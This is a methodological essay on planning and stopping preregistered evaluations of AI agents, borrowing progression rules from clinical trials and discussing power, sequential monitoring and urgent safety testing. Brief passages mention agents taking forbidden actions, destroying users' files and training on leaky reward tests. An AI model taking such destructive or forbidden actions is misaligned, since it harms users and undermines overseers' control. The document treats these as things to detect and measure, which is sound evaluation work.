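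Ding and colleagues had calculated the power in advance by simulation. If the true rate was 3%, the hypothesis had a 40% to 48% chance of passing, depending on whether losses clustered within tasks. At 5%, the chance was 88% to 95%. A KILL was more likely than not even if the hypothesis was barely true, and they warned in the registration that a negative result would not establish the absence of an effect. The benchmark is also too small to settle the question for tasks rather than patches, because even if all 91 Go tasks available for sampling had passed without a rejection, the upper limit on the share of tasks with a rejection would have been 3.24%.

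A second registration extended the study to 63 more Go tasks. On one of them, the reference solution failed one of its three baseline runs. The plan allowed no such failures, so the extension was inconclusive. The researchers did not drop the task or repeat the run. They had predicted no rejections but saw them on two of the 59 eligible tasks, including the one with the failed baseline run.

Following the rule was right, but the rule was fragile because a random crash in any of the 177 baseline runs (three for each of the 59 eligible tasks) could invalidate the extension. If reference solutions crash once in 200 runs for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least one failure is 59%. The plan could have specified a fixed number of extra runs after a failed control, or the removal of the affected task from every arm.

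The clearest finding about offline grading came from a feasibility stage. The researchers selected 11 tasks whose reference solutions change a software dependency, and graded other accepted patches with only the packages that the reference solution needs. This setup rejected 6 of 15 patches, and all six passed once their own packages were available. Such a grader can therefore reject correct work, but the tasks were too selective a sample to estimate how often it does. In a separate registered study in the same paper, which did reach a verdict, the researchers re-ran 1,929 evaluations from the archive of a self-improving coding agent and found that neither its choice of best agent nor its ranking of system variants changed.

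### Rules that the code never carried out

A registration can state a rule that the analysis software never applies. In Pinto's project, an autonomous AI research loop wrote the registrations, built the instruments, ran the experiments and scored them. Pinto searched the code for every outcome that the 299 decision rules in the project's 47 registered designs could produce. For two rules in a completed study, the code could produce neither of the registered outcomes. The project later added the missing analyses, and both predictions held, but by then the data were known.

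An early version of the search tool matched labels so loosely that it reported no missing outcomes. Pinto fixed it and then confirmed that it could find 170 outcomes that the code had demonstrably produced.

The study with the missing analyses compared two ways of handling a model's stored computations between turns, with 7,400 episodes for each. It also failed a control that required both sets of episodes to cover identical items, because one set covered 199 items and the other 200. Pinto therefore left the main questions unscored. If the plan had included a rule to analyse only the 199 shared items, the comparison could probably have gone ahead.

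The code implemented some rules only partly. One gate required steering in chat to change behaviour by at least 25 points and to outperform random vectors of the same size, but the code checked only the first condition. Pinto applied the second condition afterwards, which removed one comparison but none of those supporting the main result.

A more important discrepancy is that two registrations excluded doses above a validity limit, while the main analysis kept them under a rule that was also in force before the paid runs. Only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, clearly needed a stronger dose as an agent than in chat. When those doses are excluded, its interval includes zero. The claim that the shift goes in different directions for different models therefore depends on which of the two registered rules is applied.

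### Which checks would have caught the problem

| Study | What prevented a verdict | Power calculation | Dry run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto, scaffold edits | The cheap measurement could not rank the edits | No | Yes; the free gate served as one |
| Pinto, stored computations | The two item lists differed by one item | No | Perhaps |
| Chen and colleagues, robot guidance | No success in the replays | Yes, it would have shown that one replay is too few | No |
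| Chachamovits, second study | A different rule replaced the signed one | No | Only with a check of the code against the plan |
| Chen, translated documents | Too few episodes for a difference of about 1 point | Yes; it gave 17% power | No |
| Dhuri, forbidden actions | 15 runs per arm, and few attempts | Yes | No |
| Dhuri, missing comparison | Two arms always ran behind the filter | No | Yes, with a count of filtered runs in each arm |
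| Dhuri, bugs | No bugs in any arm | Only with a bug rate from a pilot | Yes |
| Ding and colleagues, main run | Only 59 patches could have failed | Yes, if it counted only those patches | No |
| Ding and colleagues, extension | One control run failed | Yes, applied to the controls | Unlikely |

Shortages of data are the easiest problem to catch, sometimes with simple arithmetic. Pinto registered, but has not yet run, an analysis that would correlate two rankings of four models. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083, and no result could reach significance at the 5% level. A power calculation helps only if someone acts on it, though. Ding and colleagues went ahead knowing that their chance of detecting a 3% rate was below one half, which was defensible because they also wanted to detect larger losses, for which the power was good.

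Studies of rare events need a pilot, because a power calculation based on a guessed event rate can be badly wrong, as the study of memory in robots found.

A dry run catches faults that occur every time, such as Dhuri's misplaced filter. It is much less likely to catch a control that fails once in 200 runs, so the plan needs a rule for handling such a failure. A dry run can also miss rules that the code does not implement, because the program still finishes and prints a result. The best check is to feed the analysis made-up data for each registered verdict and confirm that every verdict can appear. This extends the positive and negative controls that Shin and colleagues ran on their scripts for the shooting game. Such a check would have exposed Pinto's missing outcomes and forced Chachamovits to code the signed selection rule before using a different one.

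### What these records cannot show

Six papers are not enough to establish how often registered agent studies stall or which cause is most common. All six were published by choice, whereas a team that abandons a registered study may leave nothing for readers to find. Three of the six came from independent researchers, so the papers provide little evidence about practice in large laboratories. Most of the accounts of what went wrong also come from the researchers who ran the studies.

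These six papers also have no comparison group of unregistered studies. Unregistered projects may run out of data or lose a control just as often, and their authors can then change the question and publish a positive result. The openly reported failures in the six papers are consistent with registration making such changes harder, but the authors may be unusually candid people who would have reported them anyway.

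The records also don't show whether the gates stopped the right experiments, because nobody ran Pinto's $205 experiment or the held-out tests of the rejected robot guidance. By running a random sample of the experiments that fail a gate, researchers could estimate how often gates stop experiments that would have produced useful results.

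## How a project decides to go ahead, revise or stop

Pinto's planning software blocked a $205 experiment, while Ding and colleagues launched a run that they knew would probably fail to detect a loss rate of 3%. In both cases the researchers had worked out beforehand what they could and couldn't learn from the run. A team without a written rule for when to proceed tends to launch because it has already built everything.

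### A rule with five conditions

Before it estimates any variances, the team in the running example could adopt a rule to launch the confirmatory run only if all five conditions are in the "go" column.

| Condition | Go | Revise | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Tasks, grader and both scaffolds pass every eligibility gate | The team can repair the fault and repeat the gate | The team cannot repair the fault |
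| Power | MDE of at most 5 points with at most 2,000 episodes | MDE above 5 points, but another design might reach 5 | No affordable design reaches 5 points |
| Sealed tasks | No variant has run on any of them | Somebody has opened a few; the team removes them and recalculates the MDE | Too few remain, and the team cannot get more |
| Analysis code | The frozen script passes its controls and can produce every verdict | The script fails; the team fixes it and tests it again | |
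| Use of the results | The team has written down what it will do after each verdict | Some verdict has no action attached | The team would do the same thing after every verdict |

The condition on sealed tasks is somewhat ambiguous. Nguyen's third candidate had never run on the 128 tasks used to test it, but Nguyen had built it after learning how the second candidate did on the same tasks. The registration included both facts before the run, so readers can judge the reuse, but a stricter rule would have required new tasks.

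Teams most often neglect the last condition. Pinto wrote down the consequences of null and unfavourable results before every paid experiment. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of where an embodied agent should store its experience, had 76% power to detect a gain of 20 points. If the estimate came out lower, the researchers planned to look for the cause instead of adding arms to the experiment. The estimate was 6 points (95% interval −4.5 to 16.4), and they followed the plan.

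A negative result is more useful if the researchers have decided in advance how small an effect must be for them to ignore it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined whether small models learn to program less well when the tests used in training accept some wrong answers. Before any pilot, the researchers set 1.5 points as the largest loss they would call benign. The loss was below that limit, and they claimed only this result, for models of that size and training runs of that length, rather than claiming that faulty tests do no harm.

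### How clinical trials make the decision

Medical researchers have used such rules for much longer. They often run a pilot trial first to learn whether they can recruit patients, deliver the treatment and collect the data. An external pilot is a separate study whose data are left out of the main trial's analysis. An internal pilot is the first phase of the main trial, and its data count towards the final result.

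*Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* (Avery, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) recommends traffic-light progression criteria, with green for go, amber for amend and red for stop. The criteria mostly concern recruitment, adherence to the protocol and completeness of the data. *Protocol for a multicentre randomised controlled trial of STeroid Administration Routes* sets such criteria for a trial of treatments for sudden hearing loss. After nine months, the result is green if recruitment is on target, at least 90% of patients follow their assigned treatment and fewer than 5% have dropped out. It is red if recruitment or adherence is below 70%, or if more than 10% have dropped out. A red result leads to a discussion with the funder and an independent steering committee, rather than an automatic stop.

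Pilots rarely score the same colour on every criterion. In *Hospital-based caregiver intervention for people following hip fracture surgery (HIP HELPER)*, 39% of screened patients were eligible, just short of the 40% needed for green. Of the eligible patients, 11% agreed to take part, far below the red limit of 20%. No patients received the other group's treatment, so that criterion was green. The researchers could not assess one criterion because too few carers had filled in their logs. An agent project should decide in advance how to treat a missing measurement, and the safest choice is to count it as a failure.

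Avery and colleagues describe trials that ended at each colour. A trial of a computerised scale that trains obese children to eat more slowly missed every criterion and stopped. A trial of obesity surgery found more eligible patients than expected but fewer willing to join, so the team revised its recruitment forecast and went ahead. A trial of physical activity in deprived neighbourhoods missed its criteria, went ahead with changes, and later closed early because it could not recruit and keep enough participants.

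Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, extended the standard reporting checklist for trials to pilots. They say researchers should build the decision process into the pilot's design and report any criteria they set in advance. They also warn against rigid thresholds, because a small pilot can miss one by chance. In one of their examples, researchers wanted at least 50% of the medical practices they contacted to take part, and only 24% did. The researchers concluded that they should change the protocol, not that the trial was impossible. That may have been right, but a team can explain away any failure this way, so somebody outside the team should judge whether the proposed change is realistic.

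### Who decides, and why the rule comes first

In British publicly funded trials, the research team and the funder usually agree on the criteria when the team applies for funding. A steering committee independent of the team then helps assess the results. Few agent projects have such a committee, but the developer of the new scaffold shouldn't make the decision alone. A colleague from another team could hold the sealed tasks and release them only when all five conditions are met. That colleague needs the gate results and the MDE, but not B's lead over A, because knowing it could tempt them to relax the rule or give up too soon.

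Software can check most of the conditions. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plans analyses of brain scans, but fixed code determines which findings it may report. In a test on 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as a sample that was too small, the code wrongly supported at most 3%, while the comparison methods, including language-model judges, supported 23% to 38%. Because the code was strict, however, the system recovered at most 61% of the claims that the scientific literature supports.

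A team that writes its criteria after a pilot can choose thresholds that the pilot happens to meet. Mellor, Eddy and colleagues (2021), in *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial*, give this as the reason for setting them beforehand. They reviewed 160 publications on pilots with progression criteria, 37 of which reported finished pilots. Of those 37 teams, 30 intended to run a full trial but only 17 had strictly met all their criteria, so at least 13 planned to proceed after missing one or more. Some may have had good reasons, such as a fault they could fix. Only 12 of the 160 publications identified who had set the criteria, so readers usually can't tell how independent the decision was.

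### A pilot's effect is a poor guide

In *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations*, Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues (2006) warn that researchers who plan a main study around the effect measured in a small pilot are likely to abandon studies worth doing and to underpower the studies they carry out.

For example, suppose B's true gain is 5 points, and the team runs each scaffold once on 50 tasks in a pilot. With the variances from the running example, the standard error is 6.3 points. If the team continues only when the estimated gain is at least 5 points, it abandons a worthwhile scaffold half the time. When it continues, the pilot's estimate averages about 10 points. A main run with 80% power to detect a gain of 10 points has only 29% power to detect the true gain of 5.

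*Pilot Studies*, guidance from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), recommends planning around the smallest difference that would change practice. The team in the running example uses 5 points.

### Where the comparison with trials fails

An agent episode usually costs far less than a patient's treatment, so a team can afford to run several external pilots and discard their data. This reduces the need for an internal pilot, which would open some of the sealed tasks early. The main worry in clinical trials is recruiting patients, and the equivalent for agent evaluations is finding enough eligible tasks. A team can run another thousand episodes overnight, but it may need months to write and check another hundred tasks.

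A provider may withdraw a model halfway through a project, so a go decision for an agent evaluation should have an expiry date. If the model changes before the run starts, the team needs to repeat the gates and check the variances again. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by agents, named three models for its confirmatory test and a fourth as a replacement in case one proved unusable. It also specified that if the researchers repaired the test harness after one of these models had run, that model would no longer count as unseen. Vaccaro suggests keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs, since it may be impossible to run the model again.

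A clinical trial that can't answer its question exposes patients to risk and inconvenience for nothing, so its organisers have a moral reason to stop it. Most agent evaluations put nobody at risk, and a badly planned one mainly wastes money and sealed tasks. Stopping is therefore less urgent, but there is also no ethics committee to check whether the study is large enough.

### The running example decided

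The team has 200 eligible sealed tasks and a budget of 2,000 episodes, enough to run each of the two scaffolds five times on every task. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is 5.6 points, which is above the smallest effect of interest, so the decision is no-go.

With 333 tasks and three runs per scaffold on each task, the team would use 1,998 episodes and the minimum detectable effect (MDE) would be 4.9 points, so the project would go ahead. If only 200 tasks exist, the team needs 11 runs per scaffold on each task, or 4,400 episodes, to reach an MDE of 5 points.

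The two designs lead to different decisions even though their power is similar. If B's true gain is 5 points, the first has a 71% chance of a statistically significant result and the second has 82%. The second design passes only narrowly, because its MDE would exceed 5 points if the variance were just over 6% higher than the team estimated. A cautious team would add an amber zone to its rule, for example an MDE of 4.5 to 5.5 points, in which it must improve its variance estimates or find more tasks before going ahead. With 500 tasks and two runs each, the MDE would be 4.4 points for the same 2,000 episodes, and the variance could be 27% higher than estimated before the design failed.

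### The chance of each verdict

The 82% applies only if B's true gain is 5 points, and the team doesn't know whether it is. O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell (2005) argue in *Assurance in clinical trial design* that power is therefore a poor guide to a trial's chance of success. Assurance is power averaged over all the effects the researchers consider plausible, weighted by how plausible they find each one.

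If the old scaffold is about as good as the average variant, the expected true gain in the earlier example of selection is 4.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Averaged over this uncertainty, the design with 333 tasks has a 62% probability of finding a statistically significant gain (its assurance), compared with 82% power if the true gain is 5 points.

The same calculation gives the chance of each registered verdict:

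| Verdict | Chance | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| *Adopt B* | 40% | Installs B |
| *No worthwhile gain* | 17% | Keeps A and stops work on B |
| *Unresolved* | 43% | Keeps A, and may develop B further |

A run with a 43% chance of an unresolved result may still be worthwhile, because it has a 40% chance of changing which scaffold the team uses. The team can decide whether that chance justifies 2,000 episodes, depending on how it will use the result. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* suggests tolerating more unresolved comparisons when someone can simply send them for a fuller test, and fewer when a purchase depends on the result.

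Assurance has two weaknesses. First, it can't exceed the chance that the effect is real, so for a doubtful treatment it may stay below the usual 80% at any sample size, as *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance* (2023) explains. In the running example, even unlimited data would leave the chance of adoption at about 38%, which is the chance that B's true gain is at least 5 points. Second, the common definition counts significant results even when the true effect is zero or too small to matter, as Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *A review of Bayesian perspectives on sample size derivation for confirmatory trials*. They prefer the chance that the result is positive and the effect is large enough to matter. For the team, that chance is 29%, and there is a further 11% chance that they would adopt a scaffold whose true gain is below 5 points.

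The team should use assurance alongside the minimum detectable effect (MDE), because a developer who favors B can raise the assurance just by being optimistic.

### After a no-go

The team with 200 tasks has several ways forward.

**More tasks or runs.** If each new task again costs as much as 12 pairs of episodes, the 133 extra tasks would cost as much as about 3,200 episodes, compared with 2,400 extra episodes for the design with 11 runs. Adding some of both costs less than either option. With 36 new tasks and six runs per scaffold on each of the 236 tasks, the MDE is 5 points and the extra cost equals that of about 1,700 episodes. The new tasks must be of the same kind as the old ones and pass the same gates.

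**A larger effect of interest.** If the smallest gain that mattered to the team were 6 points, the original design would pass. Kunzmann and colleagues note that trial planners sometimes choose an effect because the sample they can afford would detect it. The team can raise the threshold if it has learned something relevant, for instance that installing B will take six weeks instead of two, but not because its budget is tight. It should record the old threshold, the new one and the reason, and ask the colleague who holds the tasks to agree.

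The team could narrow its question and ask whether B is better on these 200 tasks instead of on all tasks like them. The variation between tasks then drops out of the calculation, and five runs per task give a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 3.4 points. This makes sense if, for example, the 200 tasks are a backlog that the agent will work through. Restricting the question to one type of task is less helpful, because it leaves fewer tasks. With 80 tasks and 12 runs each, the MDE is 7.8 points, so the team would need a good reason to expect a much larger gain on that type.

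**No confirmatory run.** The team can also stop and publish what it learned in development, keeping the sealed tasks for a better candidate.

### What a development-only report may say

Such a report can be useful to other teams, particularly if it includes the variance estimates and the failed gates. Vaccaro expects papers without a registration to describe the whole search and to present their results as exploratory. For the running example, the summary might read:

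> We tried 20 scaffold variants on 100 development tasks. The best, B, scored 8.6 points above the average variant. We chose B because of this score, so its true advantage is probably smaller. We planned to compare B with our current scaffold on 200 sealed tasks, but the design we could afford would reliably detect only gains of 5.6 points or more, and we needed to detect a gain of 5 points. We did not run the comparison, and the sealed tasks remain unopened. We are keeping the current scaffold.

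The rest of the report would list every variant and its score, the cost, the variances, and any change the team made to the grader.

| The report may say | The report may not say |
|---|---|
| B had the best development score and deserves a test | B is better than A |
| About half of B's lead is probably luck, under stated assumptions | B raises the success rate by 8.6 points |
| The planned design was too small for the question | The evaluation found no difference |
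| B did especially well on one type of task, which suggests a new hypothesis | B's results on that type confirm why it works |
| The team might adopt B anyway if the change were cheap and easy to reverse | A preregistered evaluation supports adopting B |

A significance test of B's lead doesn't belong in the summary either. The system built by Wei and colleagues has a useful practice of labelling each claim it withholds with the reason, such as "under-powered" or "non-replicated", so that nobody mistakes an untested claim for a refuted one.

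### Pooling small runs

Some researchers would object to the no-go because the 200-task run would produce 2,000 valid episodes, which someone could later combine with other results. They are right that this is possible, and two runs of that size on different tasks have a combined minimum detectable effect of 4.0 points. If small groups ran only studies that had enough power on their own, much of this evidence would not exist.

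Pooling works only if it includes every run. When teams publish only the runs that happened to score well, the combined estimate is too high, and adding more such runs makes it more precise without removing the bias. The runs must also measure the same thing, which is difficult when the model, the scaffold or the grader changes every few months.

If the first result influences whether a team runs a second batch, testing both batches together can also raise the chance of a false positive. Suppose a team tests its first batch at the 5% level and, if the result is not significant, adds a batch of equal size and tests everything together at 5%. Its overall chance of a false positive is 8.3%. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether reminding a small coding agent of its last finding helps it. After seeing the result for 48 pairs of runs, the researchers avoided this problem by registering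 a separate test on 50 more tasks and making the analysis of all 98 pairs secondary.

A team that wants to contribute to a pool of results should register the small run as an estimate, promise to publish it whatever the result, and fix the tasks, model version and scoring in advance. It should also accept that the run probably won't settle the team's own decision to go ahead, revise or stop. If sealed tasks are scarce, the run may not be worthwhile, because the team can't reuse them as unseen tasks to test a better scaffold.

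### Monitoring instead of a single decision

Other critics think it is a mistake to decide only once. They think a team should start the run, check the evidence as it accumulates and stop when there is enough. Statisticians have developed several ways to do this without the false positives that come from repeating ordinary tests.

In a group sequential design, researchers plan a few looks at the data and divide the permitted 5% chance of a false positive among them. Eldridge and colleagues describe a pilot trial whose board would analyse the data after 60 patients and could recommend stopping if the p-value was 0.02 or less. In the running example, adding one look halfway, with the same threshold at both looks, would raise that threshold from 1.96 to 2.18 standard errors from zero. To keep the same power, the team would have to plan for up to 370 tasks instead of 333, more than its budget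 allows. If B's true gain is 5 points, the run would stop halfway about half of the time and use about 280 tasks on average. Runs that stopped early would report an average gain of 6.9 points, because only high estimates lead to an early stop.

A confidence sequence, the kind of interval tested on the poker hands, stays valid however often someone checks the results, but it is wider than an ordinary interval. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use one to estimate a model's success rate on a fixed set of questions. One way to build it is to imagine, for each possible success rate, a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that rate. If the rate is the true one, the bets don't favor the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The researcher rejects each rate for which the gambler reaches $20, and the remaining rates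 form the interval. Hsu and Shekhar also tried choosing the most informative questions as they went along, but on some datasets choosing at random worked better.

Evaluations that check the evidence as it accumulates still need a plan for when to stop. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared how well two Claude models sped up a software library. For each proposed change, the researchers measured running times in pairs. They checked the evidence after 10 pairs and then after every five more, and stopped when the evidence in either direction reached a fixed threshold or after 150 pairs. Without the maximum, a comparison between two equally fast versions could continue indefinitely.

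Bayesian methods start from a prior, which states which effects are plausible, and update it as data arrive. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that stops testing when the interval for a model's score is narrow enough. Because the tool responds mainly to precision, it offers little opportunity to stop when a model is ahead by chance. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials while changing the score by an average of 0.6 points out of 100. Those plans repeated each question ten times, and a team whose design is already close to the minimum would save less. The tool can also stop when the interval is no longer shrinking, so a team that needs a particular precision for its verdict should check that it has been reached.

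The choice of prior can determine whether the team adopts B. Suppose the 200-task run gives an estimated gain of 6 points. With the earlier prior, which expected a gain of 4.3 points, the chance that B's true gain is at least 5 points is 57%. With a sceptical prior that expects no gain and has a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance is 31%. Both calculations are correct, so the team has to register its prior, along with the probability at which it will adopt B and the maximum number of episodes. It also needs to randomise the order of the tasks, because a run that starts with the easy ones may stop before it reaches the rest.

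These designs suit a team that has many tasks and is uncertain about the effect. They are little help to a team with only 200 tasks, because monitoring can end a run early but can't provide more information than those tasks contain.

### An urgent safety evaluation

The rule so far assumes that a team loses little by not running a test. This is false when a company plans to release an agent on Friday and wants to know whether the agent will delete users' files. If the team cancels the test because it is too small, the company may release the agent without any evidence. Pilditch notes that slow evaluations also leave less time to fix any problems they find.

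A small test is still good at finding common problems. If the agent destroys files in 2% of episodes, 100 independent episodes have an 87% chance of revealing at least one case. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is only 10%. The team should therefore run as many episodes as time allows, even if the MDE is far too large for an ordinary comparison, but it must not treat a clean result as proof of safety. NCCIH likewise warns that a small drug or therapy pilot without safety problems does not show that the treatment is safe.

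Some conditions still apply. The team should give the grader a few episodes with known damage and check that it detects them, which may take only minutes. It should test the exact version that the company will release, and repeat at least part of the test if the developers change it on Thursday. It also has to settle the consequences before the first episode, with someone who is not responsible for meeting the release date:

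- If a reviewer confirms even one destructive action, the company delays the release or removes the agent's permission to delete files.
- If 299 episodes are clean, the team reports that it has ruled out a rate of 1% or more on tasks of that kind, with 95% confidence. The company may release the agent to a limited group.
- If the harness fails or time runs out, the result is *unresolved*, and the company treats it in the same way as a failure.

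Without the third rule, the schedule would favour release whenever the test goes badly. But the rule may delay a harmless agent, so a company may prefer a weaker one when the possible damage is minor or users can undo it. When the possible harm is severe, a delay of a few days is usually less damaging than releasing a harmful agent.

The evaluation can continue after a limited release. At 100 episodes a day, the team would need 30 days of clean results to rule out a rate of 0.1%. Stopping early is riskier here than in a test of ability, because the events that matter are rare. Pilditch's tool allows for this by treating the interval as five times wider when the measured rate is below 1%, so testing continues for longer. The company should decide before the release which result would make it withdraw the agent, since that decision becomes harder once customers depend on the agent.
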